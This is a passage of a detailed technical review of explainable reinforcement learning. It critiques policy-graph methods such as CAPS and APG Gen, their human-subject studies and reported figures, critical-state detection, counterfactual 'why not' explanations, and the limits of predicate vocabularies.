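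The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours was the most important feature by both measures, and it ranked first by permutation in 93.4% of the states. The optimal survival figure does not show this dependence on the last dose. Gross suggests that the agent may have learned to continue or adjust that dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that this could fail with patients outside the model.

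The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. A feature can rank first in most states while the other 46 together matter more. The policy also receives only one fixed set of feature values for each clinical state, so it may use the previous dose partly to distinguish the states. Shuffling can create combinations that no patient would have, such as a large previous dose with an incompatible fluid balance. Retraining the agent without this feature would help to test the explanation. If it still reached the same survival probability, that would show that this network depends on the feature even though the task does not require it.

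*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) also examines the inside of the network. It uses the same kind of chain to collect the states relevant to a safety property, then analyses which neurons tend to be active together in those states. This analysis could distinguish two networks that choose identical actions in every state, which a fidelity score could not.

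Exact checking needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of every transition, whereas APG Gen and CAPS need only recorded steps. The results are also exact only for that model. In the sepsis model, these probabilities are estimates from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and Gross warns that the results should not guide medical practice.

The number of reachable states limits the size of problem that COOL-MC can handle. Starting with nothing, the four-item agent reaches only five of the sixteen states, so its chain is much smaller than the full task. The sepsis agent reaches all 717 states, so following a single policy reduced the transitions from 112,821 to 35,045 but didn't remove any states. Storing all 47 features in the model produced files of several gigabytes, too large for the model checkers to load, so Gross gave each state a number and looked up its features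 when needed. COOL-MC also requires a limited set of discrete actions and a policy that depends only on the current state. Gross expects it to work on some problems whose full models are too large to check, but acknowledges that it can't handle sufficiently large state spaces.

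## Do people predict an agent better with a labelled graph?

McCalmon and colleagues tested how well people can read policy graphs, using workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The workers looked at a picture from Mountain Car, found the matching node in a graph, and predicted the agent's next action. Workers given a CAPS graph did far better than those given a graph from either of two older methods. However, only the CAPS graph had labels in words, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from them.

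### The Mountain Car study

The researchers picked three frames by hand from one episode. The frames showed the car on the left slope, at the bottom of the valley and on the right slope. Workers saw one frame at a time and answered two questions:

1. Which node of the graph represents the car's current situation?
2. Which action will the agent probably take next?

The researchers revealed the right answer to the first question at the start of the second, so a worker who had picked the wrong node could still look up the action at the right one.

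The study used four separate groups of workers, who all saw the same three frames. One group also saw a CAPS graph, another saw a graph from APG Gen, and a third saw a graph made with the method of Zahavy and colleagues. The fourth group saw no graph and answered only the second question.

McCalmon and colleagues recruited English speakers in North America and required no knowledge of machine learning. Each worker needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 98%, and "master" status, which Amazon gives to workers who have done excellent work on many kinds of task. They earned $10 to $12 an hour, plus a 50% bonus for each correct answer. A countdown kept them on the first question for at least 60 seconds and on the second for at least 30.

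The table gives the results for all the answers.

| Graph | Answers | Average time | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 37 s | – | 3% | – |
| APG Gen | 39 | 130 s | 3% | 28% | 3% (1 of 39) |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 115 s | 42% | 47% | 16% (7 of 45) |
| CAPS | 46 | 114 s | 78% | 87% | 70% (32 of 46) |

CAPS scored highest on every measure of accuracy, and McCalmon and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for all these comparisons. If the graphs were equally good, chance differences between workers would very rarely produce gaps this large.

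The conference paper gives the number of workers as 120, but the answers in its table add up to 163, the number of workers Liu and colleagues give in the journal version. Perhaps some of the 120 workers answered questions about more than one frame. If so, their answers would not be independent and the p-values would be too small, but the gaps are so large that CAPS would probably still be clearly ahead.

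### Where "80% against 10%" comes from

The abstracts of both papers give a larger difference. They state that people with a CAPS graph interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time, against 10% with the next best method. These figures cover only the 20 slowest answers in each condition.

| Both answers right | Slowest 20 | Slowest 30 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| APG Gen | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 10% | 13% | 16% |
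| CAPS | 80% | 70% | 70% |

CAPS therefore scored about four times as high as the next best method across all the answers, but eight times as high in the selected ones, because the selection raised CAPS's score and lowered the other method's.

The countdown already prevented the fastest answers, so there is less need to leave out people who rushed. McCalmon and colleagues also say that answers improved with the time workers spent, except with the APG Gen graph, but their figures don't fit this well. With CAPS, 80% of the slowest 20 workers got both answers right, compared with 50% of the next ten and 69% of the fastest 16. With the graph of Zahavy and colleagues, slower workers did slightly worse. With the APG Gen graph, the supposed exception, the share of right actions was 40% among the slowest 20 workers and 28% among all workers.

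The figures for all the answers are the better summary, because they don't depend on where a researcher sets the cutoff between slow and fast answers.

### Worse than guessing

Only one of the 33 workers without a graph predicted the right action. The car has three actions, so about 11 of them would have been right if they had all guessed at random, and the chance that at most one would be right is about 1 in 37,000. The workers must have shared an intuition that was wrong for these frames.

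McCalmon and colleagues chose Mountain Car because the agent's actions can surprise a layperson, who might expect the car to accelerate right the whole way. This makes the task a good test of whether a graph can correct a mistaken expectation, but a poor guide to how much a graph helps in general. CAPS raised the score by 84 percentage points here, but no graph could raise it by more than 20 in a task where people already predict the agent correctly 80% of the time.

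The low starting point also makes the other graphs look better than they are. McCalmon and colleagues conclude that all three graphs helped people to understand the agent. With the APG Gen graph, 28% of the workers chose the right action, which is well above the starting point of 3% but slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. A confusing graph could cause the same rise by making workers give up their intuition and guess. The graph of Zahavy and colleagues did somewhat better than guessing, with 21 right actions where guessing would give about 15.

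A single sentence of advice might have helped people as much as the graph did. The researchers could have tested this by telling another group, without a graph, that the car has to swing back and forth to gain speed. If that group had scored close to 87%, the graph would have added little beyond this fact.

The choice of frames matters too. Each graph received 46 answers across three frames, or about 15 per frame, and neither paper reports results for each frame. Nearly all of the 11 workers who chose the right action with the APG Gen graph might have seen the same frame. Recruiting more workers would not solve this problem, because the study would still cover only three frames from one agent.

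Still frames also leave out the car's velocity. A car high on the left slope looks the same whether it is climbing or rolling back, although the agent may act differently in the two cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this omission and that "slowly" and "quickly" in the CAPS labels are subjective. They plan to add short video clips.

### The labels and the groups changed together

CAPS differs from the other two methods in both how it groups states and how it describes the groups. In the study, the graph of Zahavy and colleagues had pictures but no words, and the APG Gen graph had neither. Workers with the APG Gen graph had almost nothing to help them match a picture of a car to a node, so it isn't surprising that only one in 39 found the right node.

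This version of APG Gen was harder to use than it needed to be. The researchers could have printed the feature list that Topin and Veloso use to describe each node, in words such as "position left of the valley floor". The result for the first question therefore mainly shows that people can't identify a node without a description.

The results on the second question are harder to explain by labels alone, because all the workers knew the right node by then. Readers can use the published percentages to separate the workers who found the node themselves from those who were told it.

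| Right action | Workers who found the node | Workers who were told it |
|---|---|---|
| APG Gen | 1 of 1 | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 7 of 19 (37%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| CAPS | 32 of 36 (89%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

With CAPS, workers who had to be told where to look did almost as well as the others, though there were only ten of them. With the other two graphs, most workers chose the wrong action or did little better than half, even when they knew where to look.

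There are several possible reasons. The older graphs may have given the wrong action for these frames, which would be a fault in the grouping. The actions may have been harder to find in the drawings, which would be a fault in the layout. Or workers may have trusted their intuition over a graph they couldn't understand, in which case the missing words would be the cause. The researchers could have narrowed these down by reporting which action each graph gave at the right node for each frame.

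Neither paper explains what counted as the right action. If it was the most common action at the node, the second question tested whether people could read the graph. If it was the action the agent took, the score also depended on how well the graph matched the agent. The difference matters most at the bottom of the valley, where the agent's policy is stochastic.

### Does the size of the graph matter?

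McCalmon and colleagues also tested CAPS graphs of different sizes. They plotted how well people understood each graph against its mean entropy, which is low if each node has one dominant action. The size that CAPS picks automatically best combined high comprehension with low entropy. Workers who found the right node then chose the right action about 90% of the time, which suggests that finding the node is the harder step.

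This gives some support to the automatic rule, whose formula has the problems described earlier, but the evidence comes from one environment. The four main conditions account for all 163 answers, and neither paper reports how many workers tested the other sizes.

Comparing graphs of different sizes also requires correcting for guessing. A worker who picks a node at random is right 25% of the time in a graph with four nodes, but only about 8% of the time in one with twelve. A smaller graph can therefore score higher on the first question even if its descriptions are no clearer or people learn less about the agent from it.

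### Separating the labels from the grouping

A better experiment would vary the grouping method and the labels independently. CAPS labels its groups only after forming them, so researchers could apply its labelling procedure to the groups from all three methods and show each graph with and without labels. The six graphs should have about the same number of nodes and show the actions in the same way.

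If the labelled APG Gen graph scored about as well as the labelled CAPS graph, the words would explain most of the original result. If CAPS still scored much higher when all the graphs had words, its grouping would explain part of the result. The words might also help more with some groupings than with others, since a short label describes a group of similar states better than a group of mixed states.

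A seventh condition could replace the graph with a plain list of labels and actions, such as "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly: don't accelerate". This list might have worked just as well, because neither question in the Mountain Car study required workers to follow an arrow to the next node. To test whether the arrows help, the researchers would have to ask which situation comes next or what the agent will do several steps later, which are the questions supervisors need a policy graph to answer.

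The researchers should also draw the frames at random from many episodes in several environments, and include moments when people's intuition is right. A graph that corrects wrong predictions might also make people doubt correct ones, and the researchers can't detect this with frames chosen to be surprising.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes an interface in which participants see a map with one marked position and predict which of five actions the agent will take there. They consult a decision tree that summarises the policy, either in full or in a shorter form that refers to a second policy for some of the actions. Both trees have the same layout, and the map gives the position's exact coordinates. A difference in scores would therefore be much easier to attribute to the content of the trees than it is with three graphs that differ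 in several ways.

### Tests by other researchers

No other group appears to have repeated the Mountain Car study. The closest independent tests involve teams of agents, where a summary must also show which agents work together.

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) built graphs whose nodes were combinations of true and false predicates. For three robots on a search and rescue mission, the graph had 63 states and 577 transitions. They considered graphs with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people, so they extracted the most probable route and drew it as a small chart showing which robots complete each task and in what order. They showed 116 participants both charts like this and animations of the same kind of route. On average, participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with a chart and 0.9 with an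 animation. This supports the idea that people benefit from a short symbolic summary of a policy, but the participants never saw a policy graph.

The same three researchers did test such graphs three years later, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025). They adapted CAPS to teams by drawing one graph for each agent and placing the graphs side by side. They compared this with their own method, which uses Hasse diagrams, where an arrow means that one task must come before another. Participants saw the information from the Hasse diagrams as a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules. Each of the 20 participants answered six questions with each method, such as whether one task must always precede another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the new method and 3.1 with the policy graphs.

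We can learn little from that result about CAPS with a single agent, because many of the questions concerned cooperation, which separate graphs don't show. Boggess and colleagues note that highlighting each agent's most likely sequence can even mislead people, because the sequences may not be likely to occur together.

The adapted graphs also seem to lack the merging that keeps a CAPS graph small, where similar situations are combined even if the agent reaches them by different routes. In the largest version of each environment, the adapted graphs had between 265 and 1,274 nodes in total. In all four environments, nodes outnumber arrows by exactly the number of agents. If each agent's graph is in one piece, it must therefore be a tree, in which routes branch but never meet again. The comparison is thus closer to a test of long lists of recorded sequences than of grouped states.

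Participants' opinions differed much less than their scores. They rated the new method significantly higher for completeness but not for understanding, satisfaction, trust or the other three qualities. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the familiar flowchart layout of the policy graphs may have appealed to people even though it was less clear about cooperation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings of confidence or understanding show only what users think of an explanation, and call for measures of what people can do with it. The Mountain Car study meets that standard because each worker's prediction was either right or wrong.

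## Can the graph answer "why not" questions?

In the Mountain Car graph, the agent stops accelerating high on the left slope. A supervisor might ask why it doesn't accelerate right instead. The graph doesn't show why, because its arrows record only the actions the agent took. Liu and colleagues extended CAPS to handle such questions. Their version finds the nodes where the choice of action seems to matter most, forces the agent to take a different action there, and simulates what happens next.

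### Which nodes count as critical?

The idea of a critical state, one in which the agent's choice of action matters greatly, comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018). A self-driving car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the car has to brake too.

They detect critical states in two ways. One is to look for a policy entropy below some threshold. The other is to look for a large difference between the best action value and the average over all actions:

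max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

McCalmon and colleagues apply the entropy test to whole nodes. Their method, CAPS, averages the recorded policy entropy over the states in each node, then outlines in red the 10% of the graph's nodes with the lowest averages. They call the 10% cutoff arbitrary.

Because the cutoff is relative, CAPS marks some nodes even if no decision in the task is important, and it can miss important nodes. In Cartpole, several nodes cover states in which the pole is falling left or right. CAPS marks only one of them, although a fall in either direction ends the episode.

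Low entropy means that the agent chooses predictably, which it may do even where the choice hardly matters. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by training their agents with a method that rewards random behaviour where it does little harm. They warn that ordinary training can produce almost deterministic policies, under which every state counts as critical. Even with this method, they found action values more reliable than entropy.

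### Deterministic agents need the opposite ranking

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that the entropy test would label every state of a deterministic policy as critical. CAPS therefore needs the gap between the highest and lowest action values instead. McCalmon and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues for this measure, but it differs from Huang and colleagues' formula. It matches the one that *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives for HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarises an agent by its most important moments.

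The two formulas can give different results if only one action is disastrous. Suppose nine actions are worth 0 and a tenth is worth −100. The gap between best and worst is 100, but the best action is only 10 above the average. The agent only has to avoid the tenth action, since the other nine are equally good.

A critical state has low entropy but a large gap, so for deterministic agents, CAPS must look for the highest values instead of the lowest. For the four-item agent, the gap between making item 1 and making item 2 in state 0011 is 4. In 0111 the agent already holds item 2, so the worst action only wastes a step and the gap is 1. Node D contains both states and has an average gap of 2.5, while nodes A, B and C each have a gap of 1. If CAPS marked the lowest gaps, it would choose from A, B and C and miss D, the only node where a mistake can waste both ingredients.

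Neither CAPS paper mentions reversing the ranking, nor do the instructions for McCalmon and colleagues' code. Before relying on the red outlines for a DQN agent, a user should run the code on a small example like this one, where the right answer is known.

### Forcing a different action

Liu and colleagues answer a "why not" question by changing one action:

1. The program starts the agent in a critical node, where it would normally take action a.
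2. It forces the agent to take a different action, a′, for one step.
3. It lets the agent follow its own policy from the resulting state.
4. It reports the episode length, which is the number of steps the agent takes to finish, and the failure probability.

Suppose a user asks why the four-item agent doesn't make item 2 in state 0011. Normally the agent finishes in one step. If the program forces it to make item 2, it loses both ingredients and needs four more steps, for a total of five. The agent never fails in either case.

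The answer comes from a new rollout, a fresh simulated run of the agent, because the graph contains none of this information about the alternative. The graph only helps the user pick a starting point and gives the figures for the agent's normal behaviour. Someone who has a recorded log and no simulator can therefore draw a CAPS graph but can't answer the question. On a physical robot, finding the answer could mean carrying out a dangerous action.

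The graph could sometimes shorten the simulation. For example, making item 2 in 0011 leads to 0100, which belongs to node A. The graph shows that the agent needs four steps from there, so simulating one step would be enough. This works only if the forced action leads to a situation the graph covers.

The starting state also affects the answer. In 0111, making item 2 has no effect, so the agent finishes in two steps instead of five. The average for node D would be 3.5 steps, which is wrong for both of its states. A tool could avoid this by reporting the range of results as well as the average.

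### Where the failure probability comes from

Liu and colleagues define the failure probability, g(s), as the chance that the agent will fail within the next H steps if it follows its policy from state s. They collect about 100,000 samples and train a separate neural network with two layers of 64 units to predict g(s) from s. They then average the predictions over the states in each node.

The graph uses fewer than 500 timesteps, so the network needs at least 200 times as much data. A user who chooses CAPS because it needs little data loses that advantage by adding failure probabilities.

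If the agent is good, even 100,000 samples may contain few or no failures. Liu and colleagues build on *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which warns that ordinary sampling can miss failures entirely and solves this by learning from related but less robust agents. They also follow *CoachNet* (2021), which did the same for three simulated robots. CoachNet's networks were much larger, with up to 1,024 units in a layer, and the paper reported the average predictions for successful and failed runs. Liu and colleagues mention only observing the agent itself, and they report no test of their predictor. A small network may be enough for Mountain Car, whose state is two numbers, but training it still requires examples of failure.

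g(s) is also hard to use for "why not" questions because the network receives a state but no action, and its predictions are for an agent that follows its own policy. If the program applies it to the critical state, the result is the same whichever action the user asks about. The program has to apply it to the state after the forced action instead, or count failures in the rollouts. Liu and colleagues don't specify which they do. A forced action can also lead to states unlike any in the training data, where predictions are least reliable.

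Users need to compare the result with the figure for the agent's normal action. Even a good Blackjack player often loses, so every node has a failure probability above zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is less clear there. For tasks without an explicit goal, they count an episode as a failure if it exceeds a set length, so the two measures partly overlap.

### One Mountain Car question

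The published Mountain Car graph has a node labelled "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly". The agent doesn't accelerate in any of the recorded steps from this node. The node also shows 47 expected steps to the end of the task and a failure probability of 0%, both under the agent's own policy.

A user could ask, "What if the agent accelerated to the right here?" The program would place the car in a state from this node, force it to accelerate right for one step, and then return control to the agent. If the new rollouts took 52 steps on average and never failed, the program would display that result and ask whether this behaviour is optimal. If the user answered no, it would ask why not and offer four options about steps and failure probability.

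With these invented figures, the answer is that accelerating right would add about five steps without adding any risk. This is useful, but it doesn't mention momentum, so the user still has to work out why the car would be slower. CAPS treats the node, where the car is high on the left slope, as critical, but it would hardly be critical in the ordinary sense if accelerating right there added only about five steps and never caused failure.

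Many people would instead ask why the car doesn't accelerate right the whole way. Changing one step can't answer that, because the agent resumes its usual strategy right afterwards. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a more suitable method, which adds a bonus for the user's preferred actions to the agent's learned action values. This produces a second policy, called the foil. The program then simulates the foil and compares its results with the agent's. Liu and colleagues object that the user must already have an alternative policy in mind and know how the environment works, but the alternative is easy to state for this question.

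### The study at Wake Forest University

Liu and colleagues sent their tool to 50 undergraduate and graduate students at Wake Forest University, although their results list 51 participants for Gridworld and 44 for Mountain Car. About three quarters knew nothing about reinforcement learning or had only heard of it. The students first read a description of the environment and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. They then saw the CAPS graph and answered three questions:

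1. How many steps will the agent take to finish?
2. How likely is it to fail from the start?
3. Which action will it take in a given node?

After that, they could ask up to three "what if" questions. At the end, they rated their confidence again.

| | Gridworld (51) | Mountain Car (44) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rose | 15 (29.4%) | 21 (47.7%) |
| Confidence fell | 10 (19.6%) | 8 (18.2%) |
| Confidence unchanged | 26 (51.0%) | 15 (34.1%) |
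| Right number of steps | 60.8% | 79.5% |
| Right failure probability | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Right action | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The students answered the three questions before they used the "what if" tool, so these scores can't show whether the tool helped. They mostly show that students could find information printed on the graph. Liu and colleagues suspect that many Gridworld students counted the steps on the picture instead, which would explain the lowest score.

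They also say that the explanations increased accuracy in Mountain Car "by 95%". No one answered the questions without the graph, so there is no score to compare against. The figure may come from the students whose confidence rose, 95.2% of whom gave the right number of steps.

### Where does 68.2% come from?

According to the journal paper's abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident after receiving the counterfactual explanations, but the highest figure reported in either environment's results is 47.7%, for Mountain Car.

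The figure of 68.2% is 30 of the 44 Mountain Car students, nine more than the 21 whose confidence rose. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues added students who began at the maximum rating of 3 and stayed there. They reason this way about Gridworld, where 22 of the 26 unchanged students began at 3, and conclude that the explanations failed to improve the confidence of only 8%. Adding those 22 to the 15 whose confidence rose gives 72.5%. This would also explain why they write "at least 68.2%" in the introduction, since 68.2% is the lower total. The Mountain Car results are compatible with nine students staying at 3 but don't prove it, because the 14 students who began at 2 and the 16 who began at 3 also add up to 30.

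Wherever the 68.2% comes from, it is not the share of students whose confidence increased. The text on Gridworld has a smaller error, giving the increase as 20.4%. The table has 29.4%, which matches 15 of 51, and the text later rounds the figure to 30%, so 20.4% is probably a misprint.

Students who began at the maximum confidence of 3 couldn't become more confident, so it is reasonable to leave them out of the calculation. Of the students who began below 3, 15 of 20 became more confident in Gridworld and 21 of 28 did in Mountain Car, which is 75% in both cases. Liu and colleagues conclude from the unadjusted figures that their tool is more effective in harder environments, but this adjustment removes the difference.

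### What the ratings can't show

The study had no control group, so we can't tell what caused the changes in confidence. Between the two ratings, students saw the graph, answered questions about it and used the tool. Any of these could have made them more confident, as could simply spending time on the task. The two ratings may also not measure the same thing, because the paper describes the first as confidence in understanding the environment and the last as confidence in understanding the agent.

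Some of the change may also be random. Students who start at 0 can only stay or rise, and students who start at 3 can only stay or fall. In Mountain Car, the average final rating was between 2.4 and 2.7 for every starting rating from 0 to 3. The explanations may have brought everyone to a similar level of confidence, but ratings would also converge if students had chosen their first ratings carelessly.

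Higher confidence would be a poor sign if the student had misunderstood the agent. In Gridworld, all nine students who began with a confidence of 1 gave the right number of steps, but only 54.8% of those who began with the highest confidence did. A fall in confidence can be an improvement if it corrects a mistaken belief.

The study's closest test of the "what if" answers is the follow-up question about whether the behaviour was optimal. Groups of students, divided by how their confidence changed, answered between 83% and 97% of these questions correctly. But the question has only two main answers, and a well-trained agent's own action is usually better than a forced alternative, so a student who always answered "not optimal" could score highly without understanding why.

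Huang and colleagues' driving study had a stronger design. They divided 60 participants into three groups. One group saw a policy's critical states, another saw randomly selected states, and the third saw a one-minute run. Each participant judged two policies, one trained for longer than the other, and indicated when they would take control of the car. Only the critical-states group took control significantly more often with the worse policy. Their ratings also tended to favour the better policy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

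Liu and colleagues could test their tool in a similar way. One group would use the graph alone, and another would use the graph with the "what if" tool for the same amount of time. Both groups would then predict the results of new forced actions without help. The group with the tool might not predict better. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, participants often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, and the complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were a reasonable size.

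## What does the chosen vocabulary leave out?

A policy graph can describe states only in the features or predicates chosen for it. APG Gen and the predicate graphs of Climent and colleagues need this vocabulary before they group states, while CAPS adds it afterwards. If the vocabulary lacks something the agent responds to, the first approach can put states that the agent treats differently in the same node. In CAPS, the nodes stay separate but may carry the same label.

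### The four-item agent without item 3

If a user forgets to include item 3 in the vocabulary for the four-item agent, the agent still sees all four items and makes items 4, 3, 4 and 1 as before.

APG Gen first sorts the recorded steps by action, which separates the states where the agent makes item 3 from those where it makes item 1. The group for making item 4 still contains both A (neither ingredient) and C (only item 3). These differ only in the missing feature, so APG Gen can't split them, however low the user sets the threshold ε. The graph has the same false loop as before, and this time no setting removes it.

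A graph built only from predicates doesn't group states by action. It also merges B (only item 4) with D (both ingredients), because the agent holds item 4 in both. CAPS clusters the full states, so it can still find all four groups, but the predicates give some of them the same description.

| Method | Nodes for the unfinished task | Effect of the missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| APG Gen | AC, B, D | A false loop, and the same features for B and D |
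| Predicate graph | AC, BD | The agent seems to choose at random when it holds item 4 |
| CAPS | A, B, C, D | One label for A and C, another for B and D |

The table ignores item 2, which never changes during this agent's episodes.

The predicate graph causes the most serious problem. In its node for holding item 4, half of the steps make item 3 and half make item 1. A second agent that follows this graph and always chooses the same one of these two actions would never finish. If it always makes item 3, it gets stuck once it holds both ingredients, because making item 3 again has no effect. If it always tries to make item 1, it gets stuck as soon as it has its first item 4. An agent that chooses between the two at random finishes, but needs six steps on average instead of four.

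Readers can recover from a missing predicate more easily with the CAPS graph than with the predicate graph. If they start at the first node and follow the arrows, they still get the right order of actions. They can also tell that a predicate is missing, and that they need to add one, because two nodes have the same label but different actions. The predicate graph has a node with two actions, but this is a clue only if the reader knows that the agent is deterministic.

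### Do the predicates affect fidelity?

Liu and colleagues claim that the set of predicates does not affect a CAPS graph's fidelity or the accuracy of its transitions. This is correct for the graph, because fidelity tests do not use the labels. In the example, the four nodes match the agent's actions 100% of the time with or without item 3 in the vocabulary.

A reader needs the words in the labels to find the right node before looking up its action. Suppose the four situations are equally common and the reader picks at random between nodes whose labels fit. The reader then finds the right node only half of the time, but predicts the right action 75% of the time because A and C happen to share an action.

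Without recruiting participants, researchers could measure how much the labels leave out. For each new state, a program would list the nodes whose labels are true of it, pick one at random, and check whether that node's action matches the agent's. The gap between this match rate and ordinary fidelity would be the measure.

The claim also depends on the state being suitable for clustering. In Blackjack, the state is three numbers: the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The environment's designers had already reduced the game to what matters, so CAPS started with a good vocabulary that its user didn't have to write. If the state were an image of the table, the cluster tree would have to split on the brightness of single pixels. Liu and colleagues suggest that users who know an environment well could combine clustering with hand-made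 features. Both the grouping and the fidelity would then depend on those features.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

A vocabulary that suits a lone agent may fail when a second agent is present, because each may respond to what the other is doing. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) studies this in Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it. Both receive the same reward, regardless of who does the work.

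The researchers trained one pair of agents with PPO in each of five kitchens. In the kitchen named unident_s, each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. In random0, a divider separates the cooks and the two sides have different equipment, so they have to cooperate. In random1 and random3, they have to avoid blocking each other. The fifth kitchen is simple.

The full vocabulary has ten predicates, which here take several values instead of true or false. Eight describe the agent's situation: what it is holding, the state of the pot, and the next move on the quickest route to each of six kinds of object. The other two describe what the partner is holding and which of eight compass directions it is in. All ten together allow 37,324,800 combinations, 40 times as many as the first eight alone.

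Domènech i Vila and colleagues compared four sets of predicates. One had nothing about the partner, two had one partner predicate each, and the last had both. For each set, they recorded 1,500 episodes, built a graph, and used 500 random seeds to test surrogate agents that chose their actions from the graph. A greedy surrogate always took the most common action in the current node, and a stochastic one drew an action from the node's probabilities. If the graph didn't contain the current state, the surrogate used a state in the graph that differed by one predicate, or acted at random if there was no such state.

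In random0, the surrogates needed the partner's direction to score well. In most of the other kitchens, they did not need partner predicates, though the direction often raised the median score or made the scores more consistent. The abstract calls predicates about the other agent "crucial" where a task requires cooperation, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one pair of agents in random0. The original pair averaged 395 points in that kitchen, but the paper shows the surrogates' rewards only in a chart, without giving their values, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

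The paper does give other figures for random0.

| Partner predicates | Nodes | Negative log-likelihood | Greedy: steps in unseen states | Stochastic: steps in unseen states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,793 | 650.5 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| One (set D12) | 3,089 | 693.6 | 30.6% | 2.1% |
| One (set D13) | 2,696 | 710.9 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Both | 4,392 | 745.5 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The likelihood seems to contradict the main finding. It measures how probable the original agents' behaviour is according to the graph, and a lower figure is better. The set without partner predicates did best in all five kitchens, which Domènech i Vila and colleagues attribute to the lower entropy of smaller graphs. The measure covers the next node as well as the action, and the next node is easier to predict when the graph has fewer nodes. If it had only one, the prediction would always be correct. The figures therefore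 can't show which vocabulary describes the agents better. Scoring only the actions would allow a fair comparison.

An extra predicate can also do harm. With set D12, the greedy surrogate spent 30.6% of its steps in states missing from the graph, but it visited only 37 different such states. It must have returned to some of them many times, so it was probably stuck.

Greedy surrogates did better than the original agents in the simple kitchen and in unident_s. In random1 they hardly functioned, while the stochastic surrogates scored almost as well as the original agents. The four-item agent without item 3 shows how this can happen. When a node mixes situations that need different actions, always taking the same action can block all progress, while choosing at random eventually produces the right one. Domènech i Vila and colleagues recommend the stochastic graphs for explanations, but a stochastic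 surrogate's success doesn't prove that the vocabulary is complete, because random choice can make up for a missing predicate.

The study also includes a "why not" question, in which the user asks why a cook holding a dish while the soup cooks moved left instead of up. The program finds a similar state in which the cook would move up and lists the differences, which are the directions of the pot, the delivery area and the nearest soup. The researchers admit that this doesn't make clear why the cook moved left. The vocabulary in their example has only the eight predicates about the cook's own situation. If the cook moved left to let its partner pass, no answer from that graph could include that reason.

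### Other common gaps

A predicate based on a threshold can't distinguish between values on the same side of it. In the Overcooked vocabulary, a full pot counts as "cooking" until its timer reaches 20 and as "finished" from then on. An agent that waits until the soup is nearly done before fetching a dish acts differently when the timer is at 2 than at 18, but the predicate has the same value at both. The graph would show the agent sometimes fetching a dish and sometimes not, without showing why. Similarly, the position predicates record direction but not distance. CAPS might put early and late cooking in separate nodes, but with this vocabulary it would describe both as "the soup is cooking".

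Adding thresholds alone won't solve this, because each new distinction spreads the same recorded steps over more nodes. In random1, the stochastic surrogate reached 197 unseen states without partner predicates and 1,260 with both.

Predicates about memory are harder to add. Suppose a patrol robot alternates between two rooms, and its neural network tracks which one it visited last. In the corridor between them, its sensor readings are the same each time, but it goes left after visiting the right-hand room and right after visiting the left-hand one. A predicate about the current reading can't distinguish the two cases. CAPS may put them in separate groups because it also clusters on the action, but both groups would get the same label. The user would need to add a predicate such as "the robot last visited the left-hand room", and would have to suspect that the network stores this information.

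A feature can also be in the vocabulary but never change in the recorded steps. The tomato predicate has the same value in all the example states from the Overcooked study, presumably because there were no tomatoes. Neither APG Gen nor a cluster tree can split a group on such a feature. A reader who sees no mention of tomatoes in the graph could conclude that the cook ignores them, though nobody has tested this. A simple remedy would be to accompany the graph with a list of the features that never varied.

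Sometimes the agent relies on a distinction that the user has no word for. Climent and colleagues' first vocabulary, for example, had no word for a pole that is tilted but stable. A surrogate agent's failure can reveal such a gap, but the user still has to work out what is missing.

Any vocabulary of states leaves out the computation that produces the action. Saulières uses the term "model-agnostic" for methods that treat the agent as a black box and explain it from its observed behaviour or through a surrogate. Policy graphs largely fit this description, although APG Gen and CAPS also use value estimates. Suppose one driving agent stops because the traffic light is red, and another stops because the car ahead has stopped. If the red light and the stopped car always occur together in the recorded steps, both agents get the same graph, and "the light is red" is a true label for both. Adding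 predicates wouldn't distinguish the agents. A researcher would have to change the light and the car separately and run each agent again, or examine its network.

### Can a language model supply the vocabulary?

Large language models have words for far more situations than any user would list. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used one to describe an agent's whole policy in prose, without a graph. An expanded version, *From Actions to Words*, appeared in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The method works as follows:

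1. It runs the agent, for example for 50 episodes, and records each step.
2. A program called a captioner turns each observation and action into text, such as a list of the visible keys and doors with their positions, followed by "move forward".
3. The method puts these captions into a prompt with the reward so far, a description of the environment and instructions for the summary.
4. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, writes ten summaries.
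5. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method averages the ten lists and picks the summary that ranks fifth in closeness to the average.

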